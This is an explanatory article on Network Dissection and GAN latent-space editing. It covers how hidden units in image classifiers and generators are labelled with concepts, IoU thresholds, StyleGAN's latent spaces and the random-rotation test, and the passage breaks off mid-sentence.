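# Network Dissection and GAN Latent-Space Editing: Finding and Manipulating Units That Encode Human-Readable Concepts

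## Units, feature maps and the latent codes of image generators

Network Dissection is a method for attaching a human-readable label, such as "lamp" or "striped", to a single hidden unit of a neural network that processes images. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) labelled each unit by measuring how much the image areas where it is active overlap with areas that people have marked as lamp or striped. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to networks that generate images, and found that setting certain units to zero removes the trees from a picture of a church. A second family of methods edits generated images by changing the list of random numbers from which the generator starts, rather than the units. A suitable change can put glasses on a face or turn the head.

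### What a convolutional unit computes

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer holds a set of filters, and a filter is a small block of learned weights, for instance three positions high and three wide, that slides over the grid. At every position the layer multiplies the patch under the filter by the weights, entry by entry, sums the products, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function:

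$$y_{ij,k} = \phi\Big(\sum (w_k \odot x_{ij}) + b_k\Big)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the patch at row $i$ and column $j$, $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$, $b_k$ is its constant, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function $\phi$ often just replaces negative values with zero. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that gives a high value on a vertical edge in one corner gives the same value on the same edge anywhere else. The grid of values that a filter produces across all positions is its feature map. A unit is one channel of the layer, meaning one filter with the feature map it produces for each image.

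From the second layer on, each layer takes the previous layer's stack of feature maps as input. Each filter has a separate slice of weights for each incoming map, and the layer adds the results into one outgoing map per filter, as *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains. A unit deep in the network therefore combines the outputs of units in earlier layers.

The receptive field of a unit is the area of the original image that can influence one value in its feature map. With 3 × 3 filters, a value in the first layer depends on a 3 × 3 patch of pixels. A value in the second layer depends on nine overlapping patches of that size, which together cover 5 × 5 pixels, and a third layer brings the field to 7 × 7. Each layer therefore adds two pixels to the field's width and height. The field grows faster in most networks because they also shrink their maps, by skipping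 positions or by pooling neighbouring values into one. After each shrinking step, neighbouring values lie further apart in the image, so the next filter spans more of it.

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) describes a network with five convolutional layers. The first layer has 96 units with maps of 55 × 55 values, and the fifth has 256 units with maps of 13 × 13. In theory, the receptive field is 19 pixels wide after the first pooling step and 195 after the last. The researchers also measured how much of this field affects a unit in practice. They took the images on which a unit was most active, covered one small square at a time, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recorded how much the activity changed. The measured width averaged 17.8 pixels after the first pooling step but only about 72 after the last. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in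 *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, later found that influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly along a bell curve.

A unit with an 18-pixel receptive field can match an edge or a patch of colour, but is unlikely to match a bed. This is one reason colours and textures dominate the labels that Network Dissection gives to early layers, while objects and their parts appear mostly in late ones. But late feature maps are coarse, so a 13 × 13 map must be enlarged before it can be compared with the outline of a lamp.

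### Object detectors in a scene classifier

Network Dissection grew out of an observation in the same 2014 study, and four of the study's five authors later worked with David Bau on the method. Their network had learned from 2.4 million examples to sort photographs into 205 scene categories, such as bedroom or art gallery. The training labels named only the scene and did not identify or locate objects in it, such as beds.

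For each unit, Zhou and colleagues collected the 60 images with the strongest response and cropped each to the region that caused it. They showed these to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and placed the theme in one of six groups ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. After the last pooling step, many of the themes were objects. Fifteen units matched buildings, nine matched people, and six matched particular types of lamp.

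Units probably come to detect objects because objects help the classifier recognize scenes. When the researchers reduced bedroom photographs to the segments the classifier needed, the bed remained in 87% of cases. Across object classes, the number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the best clue to a scene, but at only 0.54 with how common the object was.

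Still, 115 of the 256 units in that layer matched no object. The raters also saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, which leaves open what else activates it.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already cast doubt on interpreting a unit by the images that most excite it. It collected the images that most excite a random mixture of all the units in a layer, and their shared theme looked no less coherent than a single unit's. If that holds in general, a theme in the images that most excite one unit is weak evidence about the unit, since almost any mixture would have produced one. But the researchers judged rows of handwritten digits and photographs by eye, so their claim needed quantitative testing as much as the opposite claim did. Bau and colleagues later framed the dispute as two rival hypotheses. In the first, most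 directions in the space of activation values represent meaningful concepts, and single units are nothing special. In the second, training produces a basis in which concepts line up with individual units.

### Generators: from a random code to an image

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that train against each other, a scheme that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator $G$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$ and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real training image and not the generator's work. The two pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

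$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real images $x$ a high probability, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated images a low one. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise the sum and adjusting $G$ to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They also prove that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the game reaches its optimum when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and $D$ outputs one half for every image. Editing uses only the generator, whose input $z$ is the latent code. Nobody assigns meanings to the entries of $z$, and the training images have no descriptions.

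A convolutional generator contains the same kind of units as a classifier, but its feature maps start tiny and grow into a full image. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a generator that turns 512 random numbers into a 256 × 256 picture of a kitchen through 15 convolutional layers. One of its units is active wherever a lampshade appears. The layer computes the unit's values before the picture exists, so the unit is part of the computation that draws the lampshade and cannot be detecting it.

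Forcing a unit to zero in a classifier can change the class predicted for a photograph, whereas in a generator it can change the image itself. Each value of a generator's unit can affect a large area of the output in early layers and a small area in late ones. In a classifier, by contrast, the area of the input that can affect each value grows with depth. Object units therefore appear at different depths in the two kinds of network. In the classifier that Bau and colleagues studied, they were most numerous in the last convolutional layers, but in the kitchen generator they peaked at the fifth of 15 layers. Units in the generator's layers closest to the output mostly match materials, edges and colours.

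### Arithmetic on latent codes

The second line of work began with an experiment by Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), who described a stable recipe for convolutional GANs in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their generator, known as DCGAN, turned 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 image. Researchers on language had already shown that vectors for words obey a kind of arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Radford and colleagues tried the same with the latent codes of faces:

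$$z_{\text{new}} = \bar z_{\text{man, glasses}} - \bar z_{\text{man, no glasses}} + \bar z_{\text{woman, no glasses}}$$

The generator produced a woman with glasses from $z_{\text{new}}$. Each $\bar z$ is the average of the codes of three sample images, since codes from single images gave unstable results. Doing the same arithmetic on pixels gave a blurred overlap of faces, because the faces do not line up. The researchers also subtracted the average code of faces looking one way from the average code of faces looking the other way. Moving the codes of other faces along this "turn" vector rotated the heads. Both differences are latent directions, vectors that change one attribute of an image when added to its code.

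The paper also describes an early attempt to edit images through units. The researchers drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in generated bedrooms, then fitted a simple linear classifier that uses the activations of one late layer to predict whether a position lies inside a box. They dropped all 200 feature maps with a positive weight in the classifier, so the edit did not isolate a single unit for windows. In newly generated bedrooms, most windows disappeared, often replaced by doors or mirrors. The rooms kept their layout, but image quality fell somewhat. The paper shows sample images as evidence for all three experiments but does not measure what else changed in them.

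### StyleGAN and its four latent spaces

Most later work on latent directions uses StyleGAN, an NVIDIA generator that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. In DCGAN, the random code enters only at the first layer. StyleGAN's image-making layers start from a 4 × 4 grid that is the same for every image, and the code adjusts each layer's output.

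A random vector $z$ of 512 numbers, a point in the space Z, first passes through a mapping network of eight layers, which turns it into another vector $w$ of 512 numbers, a point in the space W. At each of 18 layers, a learned linear function plus a constant then converts $w$ into style values, two for each feature map. They act through a formula named adaptive instance normalisation:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

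The layer takes feature map $x_i$, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by the style value $y_{s,i}$ and adds the style value $y_{b,i}$. The normalization removes the map's previous scale, so each style controls only one convolution before the next style replaces it. When Karras and colleagues copied styles from one face to another, the styles of the coarsest layers (4 × 4 and 8 × 8) transferred pose, face shape and glasses, while those of the finest layers transferred mainly colour and small-scale texture.

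The intermediate space W is meant to make attributes easier to change separately. Suppose that the training photographs include no men with long hair. Codes in Z follow a fixed bell-shaped distribution, and every region of it has to yield a plausible picture, so no region can represent the missing combination. The map from Z to hair length and masculinity has to bend to close the gap, and a straight line through Z then changes both at once. The distribution of codes in W is not fixed, so the mapping network can leave a hole where the missing combination would be. The designers argue that training should favour a straighter W, because realistic images are easier to produce from a straighter space.

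*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) introduced StyleGAN2, which dropped the explicit normalisation because it caused blobs like water droplets in the images. StyleGAN2 instead multiplies the weights applied to each incoming feature map by a style value $s_i$, so that $w'_{ijk} = s_i \cdot w_{ijk}$, and then rescales the weights to keep the magnitude of the output steady.

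Two further spaces, W+ and S, allow finer control than W. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, looked for codes that reproduce a given photograph and got poor results in W. They therefore gave each of the 18 layers its own $w$ and named the enlarged space W+. In W+, a generator trained only on human faces could reproduce cats and even cars fairly well. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, used the style values themselves as the code, in a space they call StyleSpace, or S. For a StyleGAN2 that makes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the four spaces compare as follows.

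| Space | What a point in it is | Dimensions | What one coordinate acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | the random input | 512 | the whole mapping network, and through it every layer |
| W | the mapped code, the same for all layers | 512 | every layer |
| W+ | a separate mapped code for each layer | 9,216 | one layer |
| S | the style values | 9,088 | one channel of one layer |

Of the coordinates of S, 6,048 scale feature maps, and the other 3,040 belong to the small blocks that convert feature maps into colours. Each of the 6,048 in effect adjusts the strength of a single unit, so changing one is both a latent-space edit and a manipulation of a unit.

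### Two meanings of "disentangled"

Papers in both lines describe their results as disentangled, and they use the word for two different things.

A disentangled representation uses separate variables for separate factors. Wu and colleagues call a latent space perfectly disentangled if each dimension controls a single visual attribute and each attribute is controlled by a single dimension. Karras and colleagues require only that each factor have its own linear subspace, which need not coincide with any coordinate. Higgins, Amos and colleagues noted in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that the field had no agreed definition, and offered a formal one based on symmetries. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) still found no consensus. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines disentanglement through the generator's output, requiring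 that varying one learned factor change the image exactly as varying the matching real factors would.

An edit is disentangled if it changes only the intended attribute. Edits can be disentangled when individual coordinates are not, and vice versa. For example, a direction that mixes all 512 coordinates of W may add glasses without changing the rest of the face, even though no single coordinate represents glasses. A coordinate may also seem to affect only one attribute on a list of 40 but still change another that isn't on the list.

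Labelled units therefore raise the question of whether a single unit represents a single concept, or whether a random mixture of units would do so just as well. With latent directions, the question is whether an edit also changes other attributes. For example, a vector that adds glasses to a face might also make the person look older.

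## How Network Dissection gives a unit a label

Network Dissection labels units by measuring their responses across a large collection of labelled images, instead of relying on a person's impression of a few images that strongly activate each unit. It treats each unit as a program that outlines one kind of thing, and gives the unit the label that best matches its outlines, if the match is good enough.

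### Broden, the labelled collection

Bau and colleagues built the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset (Broden) from five older datasets. ADE supplies scenes, objects and parts of objects. Pascal-Context adds more objects, and Pascal-Part adds more parts. OpenSurfaces supplies materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplies textures. Most labels apply to exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program added colour labels by giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names. Bau and colleagues report a total of 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts.

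| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words count in more than one category. For example, "door" might count for both a room and a car.

The five sources use different vocabularies, so the researchers merged them to give each concept a single English word. They joined labels that shared a synonym, but ignored 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They also discarded words for position, such as "left" and "top", and dropped any concept with fewer than ten images. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, if Pascal-Part marks a black pixel as "left front cat leg", Broden labels it "cat", "leg" and "black".

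### From activations to a label

Network Dissection requires no further training. It runs every Broden image through the trained network once and records the feature map $A_k(x)$ that unit $k$ produces for image $x$.

Each unit then gets its own activation threshold $T_k$, set so that only 0.5% of its values exceed it across all positions in all images:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

A layer with 13 × 13 maps yields about 10.7 million values per unit over all of Broden, and about 53,500 of them are above the threshold. The scale of these values varies widely between units, but this kind of threshold makes units comparable because each one counts as active at the same share of positions. Those positions may be concentrated in a few hundred images or spread over thousands.

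Network Dissection then enlarges the coarse map to the size of the outlines in Broden. It places each original value at the centre of its receptive field and fills in the pixels between these values by bilinear interpolation, which takes weighted averages of neighbouring values. The unit's mask $M_k(x)$ consists of the pixels where the enlarged map $S_k(x)$ reaches the threshold.

The mask can now be compared with $L_c(x)$, the set of pixels that carry concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

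$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Network Dissection computes both sums over the whole dataset before dividing, so the score is a single ratio rather than an average of per-image scores. A unit's score for "lamp" is lower if it fails to activate on some lamps or activates on anything else.

The program computes this score for every pairing of unit and concept. It labels each unit with its highest-scoring concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and the unit then counts as a detector for that concept. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count its unique detectors, which are the distinct concepts its units detect. In the fifth and last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, 81 of the 256 units detected objects, but they covered only 40 different objects. Unit 79 matched "car" with an IoU of 0.13. Units 144 and 200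 both matched "mountain", with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11, so together they added one unique detector.

### What an IoU of 0.04 requires

Suppose a unit is active on 50,000 pixels, "lamp" covers 40,000 pixels, and 10,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 50,000 + 40,000 − 10,000 = 80,000 pixels, so the IoU is 10,000 / 80,000 = 0.125, and Network Dissection labels the unit a lamp detector.

Now suppose that "wall" covers 400,000 pixels and shares 15,000 with the same unit. The union is 435,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.034, which is too low for "wall" to qualify as a label. The unit is labeled "lamp" even though 30% of its active area lies on walls and only 20% on lamps, because it covers a quarter of all lamp pixels but less than 4% of all wall pixels.

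The size of a concept therefore limits the score that it can reach. Let $m$ be the share of all pixels in the unit's mask, here about 0.005, and let $q$ be the share that the concept covers. If the concept is larger than the mask, the best possible case is a mask that lies entirely inside it. The intersection is then the whole mask and the union is the whole concept:

$$\text{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{m}{q} = \frac{0.005}{q}$$

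This exceeds 0.04 only if $q$ is below 0.125, so no unit can be a detector for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, even if the unit is active only within that concept. For a concept smaller than the mask, the best case is $q/m$, which rules out concepts that cover less than 0.02% of the pixels.

Between these limits, the overlap needed to meet the same cut-off varies widely. An overlap $o$ gives an IoU of $o/(m+q-o)$, so the overlap needed to reach 0.04 is $0.04\,(m+q)/1.04$.

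| Share of pixels that the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's mask that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | out of reach |

A detector for something that covers half a per cent of the pixels may thus have more than nine tenths of its active area on other things. The cut-off is still well above chance. A mask unrelated to the concept would overlap it on a share $mq$ of the pixels, so its IoU would be at most 0.005, an eighth of the minimum for a label.

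These figures assume that the sums run over all of Broden, but they often cover only part of it, because the procedure includes only images with at least one label from the same category as the concept. OpenSurfaces images, for instance, have no texture labels, so it would be unfair to count a unit's activity on them against "striped". Within the included images, the mask may cover much more or much less than 0.5% of the pixels, which raises or lowers the ceiling. The 47 textures average 140 images each, so at most about 6,600 images have a texture label. If all of a unit's activity fell on those images, its mask would cover almost 5% of them (assuming all images are the same size), and no texture would be too common to pass.

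Colours do not benefit from this, because every pixel has a colour. The eleven colour names together cover all the pixels, so the average colour covers about 9% of them and cannot score above 0.055. A colour that covers more than an eighth of Broden can never be a label, however closely a unit's response matches it.

The activation threshold therefore affects which kinds of label units receive. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied it from the top 0.25% of a unit's values to the top 4%. Thresholds stricter than 0.5% found fewer objects, and looser ones labelled more units as colours or textures. One unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses were both relabelled as detectors for "brown". The researchers conclude that a strict threshold is needed to identify the specific thing that activates a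 unit most. That seems right, but arithmetic also plays a part, because a 4% mask removes the ceiling that kept some broad concepts from winning at 0.5%. A label such as "horse" describes the top of a unit's range, and "brown" may describe the rest equally accurately.

The other cut-off, 0.04, matters less for comparing networks. Bau and colleagues report that changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking.

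### The 2020 revision

With Broden, the method works only on images that people have already outlined. In 2020 Bau and colleagues replaced the hand-made labels with a segmentation model, a network that assigns the pixels of any image to categories it has learned. Researchers can then dissect a network using whatever images suit it, including those a generator produces.

The model recognises 1,825 concepts, of which 1,452 are parts of objects. Most of these parts come from a rule that splits each of 335 object classes into top, bottom, left and right halves, distinctions that Broden had dropped. The list no longer includes scenes or textures. The researchers also lowered the activation threshold, so that the top 1% of a unit's values count as active instead of the top 0.5%. They kept the 4% cut-off for IoU, so a concept that covers up to a quarter of the pixels can now become a label.

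The model's outlines are a less reliable reference, with an average IoU of only 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit that picks out chairs correctly will score lower wherever the model overlooks a chair. The score could also be too high, since two networks that have learned from similar photographs may make some of the same mistakes.

Bau and colleagues applied the revised procedure to VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) and materials (9), slightly more parts (25) and the same number of colours (8).

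Unit 150 in the last layer has the label "airplane". The training labels included airfields, hangars and runways but not airplanes, and many pictures of those scenes contain no airplanes. The unit's IoU is only 9.0%. As another check, the researchers tested the unit on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes that were not used to train the network. They classified an image as an airplane whenever the unit's highest value anywhere in it exceeded 23.4. This rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else) of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

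IoU measures how closely the unit's mask matches the airplane's outline, while balanced accuracy measures how well the unit's activity separates images with airplanes from images without them. A useful detector that responds to nearly every airplane can still have a low IoU, because its mask comes from a 14 × 14 grid and may cover just the tail or spill over into the sky. Balanced accuracy, however, can overstate how reliable a detector is when its target is rare. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the rule errs equally often on both sides, it raises a false alarm on 14.4% of images from the other 998 classes, and only about one in 85 of the images above the threshold shows an airplane. The unit's activity is therefore weak evidence of an airplane in a random photograph, though it would be good evidence if half the photographs showed airplanes.

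### Whether people accept the labels

In 2017 Bau and colleagues also had people judge the labels, using an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, paid raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and said whether a word or short phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection, and others were descriptions people had written for the 2014 study of object detectors. The raters did not know the source of each phrase.

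The comparison covered only units for which people had found a valid description. These were 57 of the 96 units in the first layer and 194 of the 256 in the fifth. In the first layer, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. In the fifth, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the three layers in between, they accepted 54% to 59% of the automatic labels. If units without a valid human description count as failures, Network Dissection gave an acceptable label to roughly 138 of the fifth layer's 256 units, or just over half.

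Much of the shortfall in the first layer comes from Broden's vocabulary. Units there respond to simple patterns, and its colours and textures describe only a minority of them well. Textures were still a weak point in the fifth layer. Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 39% of the automatic labels for texture units there, compared with 96% of the human labels. The gap was much smaller for object units, at 75% against 90%. The automatic labels did slightly better than the human ones for the 21 scene units, at 86% against 81%.

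Some disagreements are about wording more than substance. The program labelled one unit in the fourth layer "chequered" and people labelled it "windows"; for another, the program gave "crosswalk" and people gave "horizontal lines". A façade with rows of windows is chequered, and the patches alone may not show which description is better. As in the 2014 study, the raters saw only the patches that activated each unit most, so their approval of a label does not show that it fits the unit's weaker activations.

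### What the counts showed

Because the score was automatic, Bau and colleagues could compare networks at a scale that human raters could not have managed. The results describe networks from 2017, and the counts are now interesting mainly for what raised or lowered them.

The kind of concept that units responded to changed with the depth of the layer. Of the 57 first-layer units in AlexNet that people could interpret, 36 responded to colours and 19 to textures. In the fifth layer, 114 of the 194 interpretable units responded to objects. The automatic labels showed the same progression, whether the network was trained to recognise scenes or objects.

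ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks therefore seemed to have more interpretable units. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba give the figures for object detectors in ResNet and AlexNet, each trained once on the object photographs of ImageNet and once on the scene photographs of Places.

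| Network and training images | Units that detect an object | Distinct objects | Units per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |
| ResNet, Places | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |

ResNet's last layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256, so part of ResNet's lead comes from having more units. With eight times as many units, ResNet detected about twice as many distinct objects on Places, and most of its additional detectors repeated a concept the layer already had. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count may favour large networks. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first.

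An experiment on layer width supports the same interpretation. The researchers widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 units to 768 and simplified the layers after it. Scene-recognition accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Increasing the width to 1,024 and 2,048 units added few further concepts. The researchers suggest that either AlexNet cannot separate more concepts or separating more would not help it recognise scenes.

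Training data clearly affected both how many unique detectors a network had and what they detected. Training on scenes produced more unique detectors than training on single objects in every architecture where the researchers tried both, which fits the earlier idea that units come to detect objects because objects identify scenes. In the networks trained on ImageNet, which has many classes of dog, the most frequent detectors were for dogs. In those trained on Places, they were for water in AlexNet and for airplanes in ResNet.

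The researchers also examined networks trained by self-supervision, in which the task comes from the images or videos themselves and needs no human labels. Such tasks include solving jigsaw puzzles made from a photograph, putting video frames in order, and predicting the sound that goes with a picture. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none came near the totals for networks trained on ImageNet or Places. Their detectors often suited the task. The sound network had units for people and cars, both of which make noise. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. A network that learned to write captions for photographs, by contrast, had many object detectors. These results suggest that units learn to detect concepts useful for their network's task, though the researchers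 tested only one or two networks per task.

Some training choices affected the detectors more than others. Three AlexNets trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, but its accuracy hardly changed (49.2%, against 50.0% with dropout). Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, markedly reduced the number of detectors.

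Object and part detectors appeared after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps, each of which used 256 images. Individual units sometimes changed concepts, such as one that detected roads before it detected cars, but the last layer as a whole did not go through a texture stage before detecting objects. When Zhou and colleagues retrained a finished object-recognition network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the last layer kept their concept. When they retrained a scene network on objects, 135 did. Many of the other units switched to a concept that looked similar. For example, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls.

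Networks with more object detectors also tended to be more useful for new tasks when a simple classifier used their last-layer activations. The relation was loose, though. On some object-image datasets, the ResNet trained on ImageNet did best, even though it has fewer distinct object detectors than the one trained on Places.

### Dissecting newer networks

Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, represent each patch by a vector, and let every patch draw on every other from the first layer onwards. They have no convolutional feature maps, but their units still produce activation values that can be compared with concepts. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) describe Network Dissection and most other labelling methods as a search for the concept most similar to a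 unit's activity. Their framework defines a unit as any function that turns an image into an activation value, so it applies to any type of network. They treat the choice of a label as a statistical estimate and prove a bound on its error. Because the scores come from a limited sample of images, the chosen concept may match the unit less well than the best concept on the list, but the possible gap shrinks as the sample grows.

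Transformers lack the narrow receptive fields of early convolutional units, so they could in principle detect objects from the first layer. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) tested this on four transformers with 12 layers of 768 units each. They ran a later labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, on Broden together with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. CLIP-Dissect chooses labels from a list of 20,000 English words and needs no outlines.

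The order was the same as in convolutional networks. Colours were the largest group in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last, textures and materials were prominent in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers. The number of different concepts per layer roughly doubled with depth, from fewer than 100. Many units in the early layers shared a label, and in one model 19 first-layer units were labelled "green". A convolutional ResNet50 showed much the same pattern. A narrow receptive field therefore cannot be the whole reason why simple concepts come first. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that a network may need several layers of computation to build a complex concept even when it has access to the entire image.

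It is unclear from their results whether transformers have more or fewer interpretable units than older networks, because they kept the labels that scored above their layer's average, which leaves between 300 and 340 units per layer almost regardless of how good the labels are. Human ratings in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) provide some evidence. Raters judged units of vision transformers alongside features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a layer's activations using a larger set of directions, with only a few active at a time. In every layer, the raters found the features clearly easier to interpret than the units. When a single unit does have a clear meaning, that meaning need not match the training labels. In a transformer trained on ImageNet's object classes, *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) found that the most interpretable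 units responded to places such as kitchens and highways.

Other researchers have applied the IoU score to combinations of units instead of individual units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learned 512 directions in the activations of a ResNet18, each a weighted mixture of units, and scored them the way Network Dissection scores units. Of these directions, 407 passed the 0.04 cut-off, and they covered 269 concepts, including 165 scenes but only 66 objects. A high pass rate is expected because the method searches for interpretable directions, but the result shows that the 2017 criterion can also label many directions that do not align with single units.

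In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026), Khosla and Wehbe dissected networks they had trained from scratch to predict activity in four areas of the human visual cortex while people looked at photographs. Each output unit stood for one small volume of brain tissue, and the researchers labelled it using the 0.04 cut-off. The networks had detectors for very few concepts, unlike classifiers, which have detectors for a wide variety. The best match was "head" in the model of an area known to respond to faces, and "signboard" in the model of an area known to respond to written words. Because the networks were trained without category labels, this agreement with decades of brain research is good evidence that dissection's labels correspond to something real.

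In the same study, networks with the same design but random weights also had units that passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04, for concepts such as sky and grass. A random filter can probably match these by colour and brightness. Passing the cut-off therefore does not show that a network has learned a concept, and the most trustworthy labels are those that an untrained network does not produce.

### Concepts that are not on the list

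Network Dissection can only choose labels from the concepts in Broden. If a unit responds to something that Broden does not name, all its scores will be low and it will get no label, just like a unit that responds to nothing in particular. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the corner of a room, which is easy to see but has no common name. A unit's concept may also be narrower than any on the list. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would match a small part of the area labelled "chair", and the remaining chair pixels would lower its IoU below the cut-off.

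A unit may also respond to more than any one label covers. One unit in GoogLeNet responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets. When the first unit is scored for "horse", every active pixel on a dog counts as an error. If the unit still passes the threshold, its label names only one of the two animals. The best IoU can't show whether such a unit represents a single concept that Broden has no label for, such as "four-legged animal", or several concepts at once.

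## Whether one unit stands for one concept

A layer with 256 units produces 256 values at each position in an image. These values define a point in a 256-dimensional space where each unit is one axis. Any weighted sum of units is another direction in this space and also gives one value per position. A label such as "lamp" belongs specifically to one unit only if that unit's axis matches lamps better than other directions do.

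Szegedy and colleagues concluded in 2013 that individual units are no more interpretable than random combinations of units, but they judged this by eye and looked only at the images that activated each unit or combination most strongly.

### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to repeat the comparison with numbers. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, and replaced them with 256 random mixtures. The mixtures came from a random rotation matrix $Q$. To make one, they filled a 256 × 256 grid with normally distributed random numbers and adjusted its columns until all had length one and stood at right angles to each other. If $f(x)$ is the layer's original output, the rotated output is

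$$r = Q f(x)$$

The researchers then dissected $r$ as if its coordinates were ordinary units, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. If most directions represented meaningful concepts, rotation should have changed which concepts appeared but left their number about the same.

An example with two units shows how this can happen. Suppose one unit has the value $a$, which is high on lamps, and the other has the value $b$, which is high on beds. Rotating by 45 degrees gives

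$$r_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt 2}$$

The first new value is high on both lamps and beds, so it outlines neither well. The second is still higher on beds than on lamps, so a rotation can leave some detectors working. In the real layer, each new coordinate mixes all 256 units, with weights typically about 1/16 in magnitude, so a single unit's contribution is easily lost among the others.

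Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations $Q^\alpha$, which move the axes along the shortest path from their original positions ($\alpha = 0$) to fully rotated ones ($\alpha = 1$). The number of unique detectors declined as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet's objects. Both networks lost many detectors, and the scene network, which had started with more, lost more.

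The same experiment suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. A direction can have convincing top images and still match a concept less well than a single unit does. For the concept "head", the top image patches for the best mixture in the rotated layer looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

### Why the rotated network classifies identically

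Rotation discards no information. In the two-unit example, $a = (r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt 2$ recovers the lamp value exactly. If $g$ stands for all the later layers, so that the whole network computes $g(f(x))$, then a network with later layers

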